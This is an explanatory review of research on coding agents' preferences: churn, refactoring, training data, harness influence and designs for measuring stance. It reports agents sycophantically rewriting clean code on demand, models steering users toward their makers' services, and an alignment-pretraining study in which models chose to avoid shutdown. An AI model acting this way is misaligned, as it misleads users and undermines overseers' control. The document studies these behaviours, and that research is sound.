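They wrote t* for the first round in which the agent changed nothing, or 10 if there was no such round. The first three signals are

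S₁ = f(1) + f(2) + … + f(t*)

S₂ = f(t* + 1) + … + f(10)

S₃ = rounds with both a claim to be done and an edit / rounds with a claim to be done

S₁ measures churn before the agent first stops, S₂ measures churn after that, and S₃ measures how often the agent edits code in a round where it says no change is needed. The fourth signal counts parts of the program that the agent adds and later removes. The fifth counts parts that disappear and come back, and the sixth measures how often the agent returns to code it has already changed. The table gives averages for the 50 short programs.

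| Model | Churn up to the first stop, relative to the original program | Claims to be done that came with an edit | Additions later removed, per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.2 times | 36% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4 times | 24% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.5 times | 4% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.5 times | 4% | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0 times | 16% | 13.0 |

GPT-5.4 never stopped before the tenth round, so its figure covers the whole session. On average, it changed about three times the original program's size in code per round. Opus stopped earliest, after about three rounds on average, but then resumed and changed another 6.7 times the original program's size. Over the full session, it changed more code than Sonnet or GPT-5.5.

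These multiples sound worse than they are, because the shortest program had only 13 lines. On the student projects, which had roughly 1,400 to 2,100 lines, churn before the first stop was between 0.47 and 0.88 times the original length. In additional runs on large open-source projects, churn was an even smaller share of the original code, though a single round could change thousands of lines.

The third signal also needs some caution because Jiang and colleagues detected claims to be done by searching for typical phrases. Such a search may not distinguish an agent that contradicts itself, by saying the code needs no changes and then editing it, from one that makes an edit and then reports that the code is now in good shape. On the student projects, Opus edited in 72% of the rounds with such phrases, but some of those phrases may have been ordinary closing remarks.

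### Compliance or a taste for rewriting?

An agent that edits clean code ten times may prefer rewriting, or it may just do what the user keeps requesting. Jiang and colleagues favour the second explanation and describe the behaviour as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with users even when they are wrong. Their study can't rule out a preference for rewriting, but it mostly measures compliance, because every edit follows a request. A model with no preference about code structure could therefore score badly.

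The pattern of stopping also suggests compliance. In one round, an agent replied, "I won't make changes just because the request is repeated." Opus often declined in this way and then gave in when the user asked again. A model that preferred restructuring code would have had no reason to stop. Compliance would also explain why churn before the first stop rose when the simulated user gave concrete directions, as an experienced developer would.

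The user was deliberately unreasonable, but the first request was a fair one. Measures of code quality, such as how hard the code is to follow, improved sharply after the first round and hardly at all after that. The researchers would accept one round of cleanup, but the agents did not reliably recognize when to stop.

Although the user requested the edit, the agent chose what to change, and that choice does reveal a default. When asked to improve code that was already tidy, every model added far more than it removed. Opus added 42 classes, methods and similar parts per short program and deleted seven. GPT-5.5 moved code into new functions or classes eight times per program but merged such pieces back together only 0.3 times.

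### Do agents find the refactorings that people chose?

If agents had a developer's taste for restructuring code, they should pick similar changes when pointed to a messy part of a project. *CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler et al., 2026) tested this with 100 large refactorings from open-source projects. On average, the original developers had changed 2,605 lines in about 92 files.

In one version of the test, the agent received a detailed description of the refactoring. In the other, it received only an area to improve, in about 38 characters. Automatic rules then checked whether the old patterns had gone and the new ones had appeared, without insisting on the same names or layout. The score was

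alignment = PASS × share of rules satisfied

where PASS is 1 if the project's tests still worked about as well as before and 0 if they didn't. A faithful refactoring that broke the project therefore scored nothing.

With full instructions, GPT-5.2 scored 69.6%, and the next best model scored 34.4%. When the agents were given only the area, no model scored above 7.9%. Writing a plan first raised GPT-5.2's score to 15.1%. When it wrote several plans and a judge with access to the answer picked the closest, it scored 20.6%. The agent could sometimes propose what the developers had done, but it usually didn't do it unprompted.

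A project can have many reasonable refactorings, and the test rewards only the one that its developers chose, so the low scores don't mean that over 90% of the agents' refactorings were bad. Nobody measured how well another developer would guess that choice from 38 characters. The benchmark also includes only large refactorings, so a modest cleanup scores badly even if it was the wiser choice.

Thillen and colleagues looked at some of the patches and found that agents tended to err by changing too little. One agent fixated on a misspelled class name. Another avoided updating hundreds of import statements by adding a small layer that kept old code working. The researchers list this among "lazy, hacky workarounds", but an Eclipse developer might approve, because nobody else's code would break. When given a plan, the three strongest models produced patches two to three times as large. With detailed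 instructions, the agents also stuck to the task about as closely as the original developers had.

### Agents add more than they restructure

These studies used different models, languages and tasks, so their results can't be combined into a single rate of rewriting. But in each setting, agents seem more likely to add code than to reorganise existing code. They added input checks to functions with one-line bugs, wrote tests and guards that the task didn't require, and split tidy programs into more pieces. When they could decide for themselves what to change in a messy area of code, they did too little. These findings don't apply to whole-program ports, where the task is to rewrite the code.

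It is hard to say whether an agent with these habits favors stability or novelty. It leaves the structure of old code mostly alone, which looks cautious. But it also changes what the code does in cases nobody mentioned, and a cautious maintainer would object to that more than to a renamed variable.

In the web shop, an agent that does more than the task needs is therefore most likely to add tests and error checks around the email jobs, rather than reorganise the older feature that uses Bull. This is a guess based on bug fixes and larger programming tasks, and it could be wrong for a particular model. The best count of unrequested refactoring comes from outdated models, and the best study of current models can miss a refactoring that spans several places. Running RefactoringMiner on the newer models' Java patches would show, with little effort, whether unrequested refactoring has become more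 common.

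## Does training text cause these defaults?

Training text very probably causes some of these defaults. A model that isn't searching the web can only pick a library that appeared in its training text, and training makes it likely to reproduce whatever is common there. It is less certain that the text also gives a model general preferences, such as one for stability. Experiments outside software suggest that it could, but nobody has run one on technical preferences, and other causes can strongly affect what agents choose.

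### What the text contains

The companies behind the leading agents don't publish their training text, so most of what outsiders know comes from open datasets. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) gives a full breakdown of the data for an early open coding model. GitHub issues, the pages where people report bugs and request features, made up about 7.1% of it, and commits 4.2%. Nearly all the rest was files from repositories.

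Each kind of text could teach a model something different. Code files show which tools developers used, commits show how they changed their code, and discussions show what they praised or complained about. Suppose many developers praise BullMQ in discussions while their projects keep using Bull. A model trained mostly on their code files would tend to use Bull, while one trained mostly on their discussions would tend to recommend BullMQ.

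The largest new open corpus, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* (July 2026), contains only files, without issues, pull requests or commit history. Its training set has about 4.9 trillion tokens from 173 million repositories. Hugging Face took one snapshot of each repository, finishing in August 2025. In *Name of the Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) had added pull requests and their review discussions to the data for StarCoder's successor.

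A snapshot preserves old choices. If developers stopped working on a project in 2016, its files still list the packages they used then, which may be one reason models recall such old versions. A snapshot also shows how many projects use Bull and how many use BullMQ, but not how many switched from one to the other.

Other corpora concentrate on how developers change code:

- *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes about 100 billion tokens of commits, 74 million in all. The model had to predict each change from the commit message and the state of the project before it.
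- *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) describes two million pull requests in 12 languages, with 17.7 billion tokens.
- *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests. Four million of the requests come from the 10,000 repositories with the most stars, and another six million come from about 740,000 Python repositories.

Forum posts and blogs mostly reach models through general collections of web pages. *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) searched such collections for pages about code, using Stack Overflow questions among its examples of what to look for. These pages made up about 7% of its 960-billion-token dataset. A company that trains a general model on much more of the web would have a different mix, so these figures don't show how much developer discussion Claude or GPT models were trained on.

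### Choices made before training

The people who prepare a corpus also make engineering judgments, which a model could pick up even if no developer community shares them. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* removes all code in Python 2, which is obsolete, and drops a whole repository if most of its code is in Python 2. Li and colleagues left out languages that nobody actively supports any more, such as ActionScript. Both decisions are sensible if the aim is a model that writes code people can run today, but they also mean that the model trains on less of the old code that some developers still maintain.

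Filters can change what a model learns about editing too. For StarCoder, Li and colleagues used only commits that changed a single file, and they kept roughly a tenth of those whose changes spanned 200 lines or more ("long-range refactorings"). In 80% of cases, the training example included only a small window around the change instead of the whole file. A model that learned to edit from this data would have had many examples of local repairs and few of big reorganisations, regardless of how often developers made each kind of change.

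Even removing duplicates requires a choice between old and new. Huang and colleagues found that nearly 75% of GitHub files were exact copies. Among near-identical files, they kept the one with the most stars and the latest commit. Hugging Face also started with stars, but broke ties by the number of forks (copies of the whole repository), then by licence, and finally in favour of the oldest repository. The effect is probably small because the files are almost the same, but they can differ in details that matter here, such as a package's version number.

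Training datasets that record code changes often favor popular, active repositories. Seed-Coder's commits come from repositories with at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. These rules exclude many abandoned experiments, but they also exclude a tiny package finished in 20 commits. A model's training data might therefore include little about projects that are rarely updated but still work well.

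The Stack v3 sets no such threshold for ordinary repositories. The sample that Hugging Face displays includes a calculator, a personal portfolio and a practice navigation bar, several with no stars. Much of what models learn may come from students and hobbyists who don't belong to the communities that argue about stability.

### What happens when only popular code counts

Two experiments have tested the effect of training a model only on popular repositories. In both, the researchers trained one small model on all the code in their dataset and another only on files from repositories with at least five stars.

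In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on Python, Java and JavaScript code. The model trained on starred repositories performed worse than the one trained on all the code, although the team had expected stars to indicate good code. With 100 attempts per problem, the share of short programming problems it solved at least once was three to six percentage points lower. It was also worse at filling in a missing line. In Java, it reproduced the original line 54% of the time, compared with 64% for the model trained on all the code.

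The filter removed more than 60% of the data, so the model trained on starred repositories was trained on each file more times. Ben Allal and colleagues doubt that this repetition explains the whole difference, because the two models' scores diverged early in training, before it would have mattered much.

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1.5-billion-parameter models and also found that the filter hurt performance, even though the model trained on starred code was better at predicting its own training text. Their explanation is that starred code is cleaner but less varied, so it is easier to predict, and a model trained only on it is less prepared for other problems.

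These experiments show that the choice of repositories changes a model's skill. Nobody checked which libraries the models preferred or how much code they rewrote, so we don't know whether it also changes a model's stance. Starred repositories could plausibly push a model's stance either way, because they might contain more fashionable tools or belong to mature projects whose maintainers avoid breaking changes.

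If the researchers still have both models, they could test this with little compute by giving each model the first lines of many projects and comparing the probabilities it assigns to an established library and a newer rival. The models are too small to do an agent's work, but they can complete a list of dependencies.

### How wording can change the answer

The balance of a corpus doesn't fix a model's answer, because the prompt affects which part of the corpus is relevant. Suppose a model has learned from two kinds of text about job libraries (the numbers are invented). In forum posts, people pick the new tool 80% of the time. In repository code, they pick it 30% of the time. If the prompt gives forum text a weight of 0.2 and repository code a weight of 0.8, the chance that the model picks the new tool is

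0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40

Now suppose someone rewords the prompt so that it sounds more like a forum question, such as "What's the best job queue these days?" If this raises the forum weight to 0.6, the chance becomes

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60

The model now favours the new tool, although neither its training text nor the tools have changed.

A shift of this size is realistic. The odds of forum text to repository code rose sixfold, from 1:4 to 3:2. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change probabilities, this happens if the ratio of frequency in forum posts to frequency in code is six times as high for the new wording as for the old. Many phrases are far more typical of forums than this requires.

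This could help explain why models often recommended one library and used another in the study by Twist, Harman and colleagues, because a request for advice resembles a forum post, while a half-written file resembles code in a repository. It also means a model could absorb the habits of several communities without developing one consistent set of preferences. For example, it might make conservative choices in an Eclipse plugin and more experimental ones in a new web app.

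The example is simplified, because a model doesn't store text from forums and repositories separately and choose between them. It also leaves out post-training, which could make the model answer both prompts the same way.

### Ratings, rewards and other models' code

Later stages of training can also pass on developers' preferences. People who rate answers apply their own taste, and may reward an answer for looking thorough. When a model does the rating, its ratings reflect its own training text and raters. In both cases, a community's habits could reach the model being trained without appearing in its pretraining text.

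Training that rewards agents for passing tests could produce preferences that no developer community holds. Adding an input check rarely makes a test fail and sometimes makes one pass. Reorganising code that already passes its tests earns no extra reward and may break something. An agent trained this way should therefore learn to add checks and leave the code's structure alone, which is roughly what the studies of agents' edits found. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the companies that train agents publish too little about their rewards for outsiders to test it.

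Models also learn from text that other models wrote. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens that includes synthetic examples of code rewriting and code review. If the model that wrote the examples tended to rewrite code, the new model may learn to do the same. Its developers might never notice, since each example can be good code.

*Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article about The Stack v3, points out that a 2025 crawl of GitHub contains a substantial amount of code that AI wrote or helped to write. Training on this code can unintentionally exaggerate an existing preference. Suppose human developers choose a library in 60% of their projects, an older model chooses it every time, and that model wrote a quarter of the projects in a new corpus. The library then appears in 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 100% = 70% of the corpus's projects, so a model trained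 on them would learn a stronger preference than the human developers had.

### Agents don't simply copy developers

Two findings suggest that agents don't just reproduce what developers do, since if they did, they would do it about as often. Agents mixed refactoring into other changes less often than developers did. In the study of code preferences by Mokhova and colleagues, most models almost always chose one end of a scale, while experts' answers were spread across it. GPT-5 came close to the experts' overall spread but still disagreed with them about individual pieces of code.

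Neither finding rules out training text as a cause. StarCoder's filters show that the text a model learns from isn't a fair sample of what developers do. If other companies also removed large or multi-file commits, their training data would underrepresent refactoring.

The extreme answers could have a simple mathematical cause. Many programs make a model's choices more predictable by lowering a setting called temperature. If a model gives two options the probabilities p and 1 − p, then at temperature T it picks the first one with probability

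p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

With p = 0.6 and T = 0.2, a model trained on text from a community that leans 60 to 40 towards one option would pick that option 88% of the time. Post-training can also make a model's most likely answers more dominant. Developers may therefore be much less unanimous than the four agents in Zhu and colleagues' study, which shared the same default in all six choices tested.

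Differences between programming languages are more consistent with learned habits. Twist and Zhang found that agents use outside packages far less in Go than in TypeScript, though Go's strong standard library or the projects' existing code could also explain this. To separate these causes, researchers would need to test agents on empty projects in two languages with equally good standard libraries.

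Differences in tool quality also make it hard to tell whether training text causes any of these defaults. A good library attracts users, who write more text about it, so a model that judges libraries well and a model that repeats what is common will often pick the same one. Their choices should differ only when the popular option is clearly unsuitable. The older models used Python for a low-latency trading platform, which suggests they were repeating what is common.

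### When the harness makes the choice

*The Quiet Bundling*, a blog post, shows how much a harness can affect a coding agent's choices. In one of its experiments, researchers gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.3, 25 Python programs, each with one function that needed to call an AI model. The agents could choose any company's SDK, the library for using that company's models. Claude Code chose Anthropic's in over 80% of runs, and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time.

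Without Claude Code, Opus 4.6 chose Anthropic's SDK only 22% of the time and usually chose OpenAI's, so the earlier results don't establish that both models had learned to prefer their own company's products. The gap between runs inside and outside Claude Code widened when the prompt falsely described OpenAI's SDK as faster and better documented. Opus then chose Anthropic's SDK in 88% of runs inside Claude Code and 16% outside it.

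The post's explanation is Claude Code's list of skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent can load as needed. In one run, the model's reasoning mentioned a skill called claude-api as a reason to use Anthropic's SDK. This is plausible, but the researchers removed the whole harness, not just that skill, so other parts of the harness could be responsible. Running Claude Code with only the claude-api skill deleted would test the explanation more directly.

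The skill's description specified only when to load the skill and didn't instruct the model to prefer Anthropic. A harness could influence an agent's stance just as indirectly, for instance by including instructions for a new library and none for the old one.

Codex changed its choice more readily, and mostly switched to Anthropic's SDK after reading that the SDK was better. Its strong default therefore didn't amount to a strong preference. The agents also didn't rate code higher when the researchers attributed it to the agents' own companies, so favouring a company's products in one task doesn't imply favouring them in all tasks.

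### Models that favour their makers' services

A harness can't explain every such preference. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour services from companies connected to their developers. They wrote 20 Python scenarios, such as storing files or transcribing speech, in which several companies offered comparable services. Ten of the 13 models were connected to one of these companies. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, were controls.

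For each scenario, the researchers calculated

δ = p(model) − p(controls)

where p is the share of answers that used the connected company's services. If a Google model uses Google in 60% of its answers and the controls do so in 45%, then δ is 15 percentage points. The comparison matters because a service may be popular with all models for ordinary reasons, such as having better documentation.

When answering single prompts, six of the ten models used services from companies they were connected to more than the controls did, by a statistically significant margin. The largest gap was 18.8 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap grew when models worked as agents and wrote ten files for each project. All seven connected models in this part of the study favoured their connected companies' services, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 39.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google's services less than the controls did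 in single answers but 16.3 points more as an agent.

The agents ran in OpenCode, which isn't tied to any model company, so the preference doesn't depend on a company's own harness. Writing ten files at once doesn't fully explain the increase either. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all ten in a single answer without an agent's tools, Google's share was 43.2%, compared with 79.0% when the model worked as an agent.

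Early choices also tended to carry over to later files. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in the first file, it chose Google 90.3% of the time in four later files, though their tasks didn't require the same company. Models also followed the first file when the researchers had supplied it, especially if it used a service from the model's own developer. So a single default, perhaps one that came from training text, can shape a whole project.

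Catal and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. A company may train its model on more of its own documentation, or its raters may know its products best. Deliberate steering is also possible, but the study can't show it. The comparison with the controls also removes any preference all models share, including one they might have learned from the same public code, so a small δ doesn't mean that training text has little influence.

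An older study, *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), found such shared preferences. The seven models it tested mostly preferred Google and Amazon, even when neither company had made the model. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its answers about speech recognition. Self-preference can't explain this, but public code in the training data might, or Google's service might be unusually easy to call from a short program.

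Market share doesn't predict these preferences well. Microsoft's Azure had 23% of the cloud market but appeared in 2% of the code that the models wrote for cloud hosting, while Amazon had 32% and appeared in over 30%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that something other than popularity must be involved, such as how companies collect and process training data. Another possibility is that many of Azure's customers are the silent developers Hanselman described, who work inside companies and publish little. In that case, even a model that copied public code perfectly would use Azure less often than its market share would suggest.

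The study also measured how often models replaced a service already in the user's code. They did this in 2% of answers overall, mostly when translating code to another language or fixing bugs, but in only 0.3% when adding a feature. The replacements didn't clearly follow the preferences the models showed when starting from nothing, so replacing an existing tool may have different causes from choosing one for an empty project.

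### Experiments that changed a model's text

The best evidence that pretraining text can shape a model's disposition comes from AI safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave worse because their training text contains so much about AI systems behaving badly. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI.

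The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems acting either badly or well in difficult situations. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. Some questions used situations covered in the artificial documents, and the researchers kept the rest for a separate test. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

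| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect even on situations they didn't cover, so the model had done more than memorize answers. Much of the effect survived post-training. When a system prompt also asked the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

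The documents about bad behaviour had much less effect, and none on the other situations. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a bad habit more easily if the model has seen clear examples of it. Adding text from a community that loves novelty therefore wouldn't necessarily give an agent more adventurous technical preferences.

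*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) also reports that training on documents is an especially effective way to change a model's values, in this case to make it more compassionate towards animals. The study tested documents against examples of instructions and answers, but limited computing power prevented a clean comparison.

These results may not carry over to coding agents. The artificial documents were unusually focused: for each question they covered, about 2,800 documents described the right choice and explained why the AI hadn't taken the other one. Real developers disagree, as Zawinski and Villa did over GNOME's closed bug reports, and few explain why they kept an old library. Removing ordinary AI discussion is a closer comparison, and it had a smaller effect, though still 14 to 18 percentage points.

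The documents were also about AI systems, so the model could apply them directly to itself, whereas a blog post about a migration describes what a human team did. But a model doesn't need to identify with developers to pick up their habits, because writing code already means continuing the kind of text they produce. The link between text and behaviour may even be more direct for code.

Finally, the models chose between two written options, which is closer to a stated preference than to an agent's behavior over an hour of work.

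### Tests that could find the cause

The simplest test is to compare a model before and after post-training. A base model, which has finished pretraining but not post-training, can't follow requests reliably, but it can continue a file. Researchers could show it a web app that needs background jobs and measure the probability it gives to each job library. If it already favors newer libraries across many such choices, the ratings and rewards used in post-training can't be the original cause, but if the preference appears only after post-training, they probably are. Companies rarely release base versions of their best models, so outsiders would have to use open models.

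A stronger test would change one community's share of the training text. Perl and Haskell are good candidates because surveyed Perl developers valued stability most and Haskell developers least. StarCoder's data also contains the same amount of each language, 2.23 GB. Researchers could train one copy of a base model on more Perl text and another on more Haskell text, then give both the same post-training.

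The researchers should then test the two copies mainly in another language, such as Python. If the Perl copy is more cautious only when writing Perl, it has learned what is normal in Perl. If it is also less likely to replace a Python library, it has learned something like general caution. They would also have to check that both copies have equal knowledge of the Python libraries, since a gap in knowledge could otherwise look like caution.

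Such a test may not require training a model from scratch. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their good documents by adding them only in the last 10% of base training. A full run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, so starting from an existing model would save most of that computing time.

Researchers can also run the reverse test by removing text, but it is easy to remove too much. A model trained on text that never mentions BullMQ won't choose it, which shows only that models don't choose libraries absent from their training data. Researchers would have to remove only the praise for a library and keep its documentation, or remove arguments for upgrading and keep the instructions for doing it. They would also need to replace what they removed with other text, as Tice and colleagues did, so that both models are trained on the same amount.

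Influence estimates try to predict the effect of a document without training a new model. Let f be the model's preference for BullMQ over Bull, such as the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. The effect on f of giving document z slightly more weight in training is approximately

−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its prediction error on the document. Each ∇ measures how f or the error would change with a small change in the parameters, and H describes how sharply the total error curves around the trained model. A positive result means that giving the document more weight would push the model towards BullMQ. The sum of the results for all of a community's documents is an estimate of that community's influence.

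For a large model, H is too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. The estimate also assumes that small effects add up, which may not hold for a whole community's text. And the highest scores may go to documents that merely mention BullMQ often. Researchers would therefore be wise to use the estimates to choose which text to remove, and then check the prediction by training a model without it.

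Searching the training text is easier but gives weaker evidence. Li and colleagues released a tool that looks for passages in StarCoder's training data that resemble the model's output. A match shows that the model could have learned from that passage, but not that it would have written anything different without it.

All of these tests need access to a model's parameters, its training text or both. With a closed model such as Claude or GPT, outside researchers can vary only the prompt, the project and the harness. They can test whether a preference comes from Claude Code's instructions by removing them, but if the preference remains, they can't tell whether it came from developers' text or from Anthropic's post-training.

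## How can a model's preference for stability or novelty be measured?

Researchers can measure an agent's stance from its behavior by giving it pairs of tasks that differ in one fact. For example, they could make two copies of the web shop, one where the registry shows that the existing job library was last released two months ago and one where it shows three years ago. If an agent keeps the library in 90% of many runs with the first copy and 60% with the second, the date very probably caused the difference.

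Nobody appears to have run this experiment with an agent that has to complete the task. But researchers have run simpler versions, and their results show what can go wrong.

### Changing one fact

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models a request and two identical functions that could handle it. They added the sentence "This function is actively maintained." to one of the descriptions. GPT-4.1 used that function correctly in 79.7% of cases and the other in 18.6%. Across ten models, the gap was smaller, at 61.8% to 30.5%. (The figures don't have to add up to 100%, because a model could call both functions or neither.)

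The added sentence also made one description longer and more flattering, which could explain part of its effect. Lengthening a description helped a little on its own, and boldly claiming that the function was the most effective helped far more than the claim about maintenance. A fairer test would give both options the same kind of information and vary only its value.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, measured preference for newer text by adding dates to passages. They asked four open models which of two passages better matched a search query, using pairs that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then dated the model's preferred passage 1980 and the other one 2025, which reversed up to 25% of the choices on average. In a related test, seven models ranked 100 passages per query. All seven moved passages with newer dates up the list,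 though the larger models did so less.

The passage the model had preferred was always given the old date, so a model that changed its answer at random would also seem to favour newer text. Giving the preferred passage the newer date in half the cases would show how many of the reversals were random.

The order of the options matters too. When Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two functions with identical descriptions, it used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Each pair of packages therefore needs four versions, one for each combination of which package is older and which is listed first. The table gives invented results for how often an agent picks package A.

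| | A comes first | A comes second |
|---|---|---|
| A has the recent release | 90% | 70% |
| A has the old release | 60% | 30% |

On average, the agent picks A 80% of the time when A's release is recent and 45% when it is old, so the date makes a difference of 35 percentage points. A researcher who ran only the top-left and bottom-right versions would find a 60-point difference and might attribute all of it to the date.

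Researchers could make two packages otherwise identical by putting two copies of one working library on a private registry under invented names. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, suggest a similar design for experiments on people, and also suggest testing coding agents on packages with different numbers of stars and downloads. Invented names keep the agent from relying on what its model learned about Bull. However, an agent may be less likely to choose an unfamiliar package, so some tests should use real ones.

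### Weighing several facts at once

Real packages differ in several ways at once. Market researchers handle this with conjoint analysis, in which they have people judge products that vary in several features, then work out how much each feature matters. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) explains that in early versions people scored each product, while in later ones they picked one of several, which is closer to a real decision.

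For an agent choosing between packages A and B, a simple model of the choice is

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ × age + w₂ × popularity + w₃ × fit + w₄ × switching cost

Here p is the probability that the agent picks A, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Each of the four quantities is A's value minus B's. Age is the number of years since the last release, fit is how well the package suits the task, and switching cost is the work needed to adopt it. The weights describe how strongly each difference affects the choice. Researchers estimate them by finding the values that make the agent's recorded choices most probable.

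Suppose the weight on age is −0.4 per year and A's last release is three years older than B's. The age difference then lowers the log-odds of picking A by 1.2, which multiplies the odds by e^(−1.2), or about 0.30. If the agent would otherwise split its choices evenly, the odds fall from 1 to 0.30, and the probability of picking A falls from 50% to 0.30 / 1.30, or 23%. If the agent would otherwise pick A 90% of the time, the odds fall from 9 to 2.7 and the probability falls to 73%. The effect of the same weight on the probability therefore depends on how often the agent would otherwise pick A.

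In the web shop, an agent might prefer libraries with newer releases and still usually keep Bull. If Bull's last release is two years older than BullMQ's, that lowers Bull's score by 0.8. Moving to BullMQ would mean editing four files, and each edit avoided by keeping Bull raises its score by 0.3, or 1.2 in total. The sum is 0.4, so the agent keeps Bull about 60% of the time. Someone who saw only these choices might wrongly conclude that the agent prefers older libraries.

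*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that choices of this kind reveal only the ratios between weights. An agent with weights of −0.8 and 0.6 makes the same trade-offs as one with −0.4 and 0.3, but more consistently. For both, an extra year since the last release matters as much as editing 1.3 more files. Comparing models by these ratios avoids mistaking a more consistent agent for one with a stronger preference.

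Some evidence suggests that a weighted sum describes models' choices well. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked four fairly small models, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two options. In the software version, each option was rated low, medium or high for capability, ease of adoption, reliability and maintainability, and the models had to pick the one that would serve a small engineering team best over five years. Weights fitted to the choices in 400 problems predicted 80% of the choices in 100 new ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

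However, these models saw four ratings and answered A or B, whereas an agent in a real project has to find the relevant facts itself. The formula also assumes that every year matters equally. The difference between one month and one year may hardly affect an agent's choice, while the difference between one year and three may affect it a lot. Researchers can check this by estimating a separate weight for each of several ages.

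### A test for each stance

Liking new tools, being quick to rewrite code and being quick to drop quiet projects each need their own task.

| Stance | Task | Fact to vary | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking new tools | Add a feature to a project that has no library for it | When each available library first came out | What the finished feature uses |
| Quick to rewrite | Fix a bug in a module that otherwise works | The module's age in the commit history | Restructuring that the fix didn't need |
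| Quick to drop quiet projects | Add a feature that an existing package could support | When that package had its last release | Whether the package stays and the new feature uses it |

In the test of new tools, both libraries should have recent releases. Otherwise, the agent might avoid the older one because it looks neglected rather than because it is old. The agent should also be free to write its own code instead of using either library, because current agents often do. With three or more options, each gets a score from the weighted sum, and the probability of picking an option is e^score divided by the total of e^score for all options.

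To test how readily an agent rewrites code, researchers could plant a bug with a known smallest fix and measure churn and refactoring beyond that fix. They could also make patching more laborious by requiring the same fix in two, five, ten or twenty places, and find the number at which half the runs restructure the module instead. An agent that reaches this threshold at five places is more inclined to rewrite than one that reaches it at twenty. The threshold is easier to interpret than a count of changed lines.

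The test of quiet projects needs two extra versions. In one, the package has a serious security hole that nobody has fixed. An agent that keeps the package even then may not be checking its packages, so keeping a quiet one doesn't show that it values stability. In the other, the maintainers explain in the README that the package is finished and that they still answer bug reports. An agent that replaces this package is probably reacting to the date alone. Some of the tasks proposed in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* could be adapted for this test, because they also reward an agent for reusing a suitable package.

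The requests shouldn't mention the choice between stability and novelty, or the agent will know that someone wants it to choose. Sharma and colleagues followed this rule in their study of outdated versions. They also recorded the latest release of each package on a fixed day. Any test with real packages should do the same, because registries change constantly.

### Comparing advice with action

Each task should also have a version that asks only for advice. The agent should answer it in a separate session, since an agent that has just recommended BullMQ may install it to stay consistent. Twist and colleagues found that older models often used different libraries from the ones they recommended, and the gap may be different for current agents.

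The size of this gap depends partly on which answers the researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in two ways for each of 24 models. One ranking came from abstract questions about which of two values mattered more, and the other came from the models' choices in detailed dilemmas. The researchers compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau.

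When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two was about 0.2. When it could answer the abstract questions with "equal" or "depends", the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its clearer preferences counted. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they picked a side so rarely that there was little left to rank.

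A request for advice about Bull should therefore let the model answer that either library would do. An agent doing the work has to pick one or stop and ask the user. Researchers should count asking as a separate outcome, because it doesn't show a preference for either library.

Models also describe their own priorities poorly. Yamin and colleagues gave four model settings medical cases in which they could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers used these decisions to estimate how heavily each model weighed a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. They also asked the models to state their weights. The table shows how many decisions each set of weights accounted for.

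| Model | Weights estimated from decisions | Weights the model stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% |

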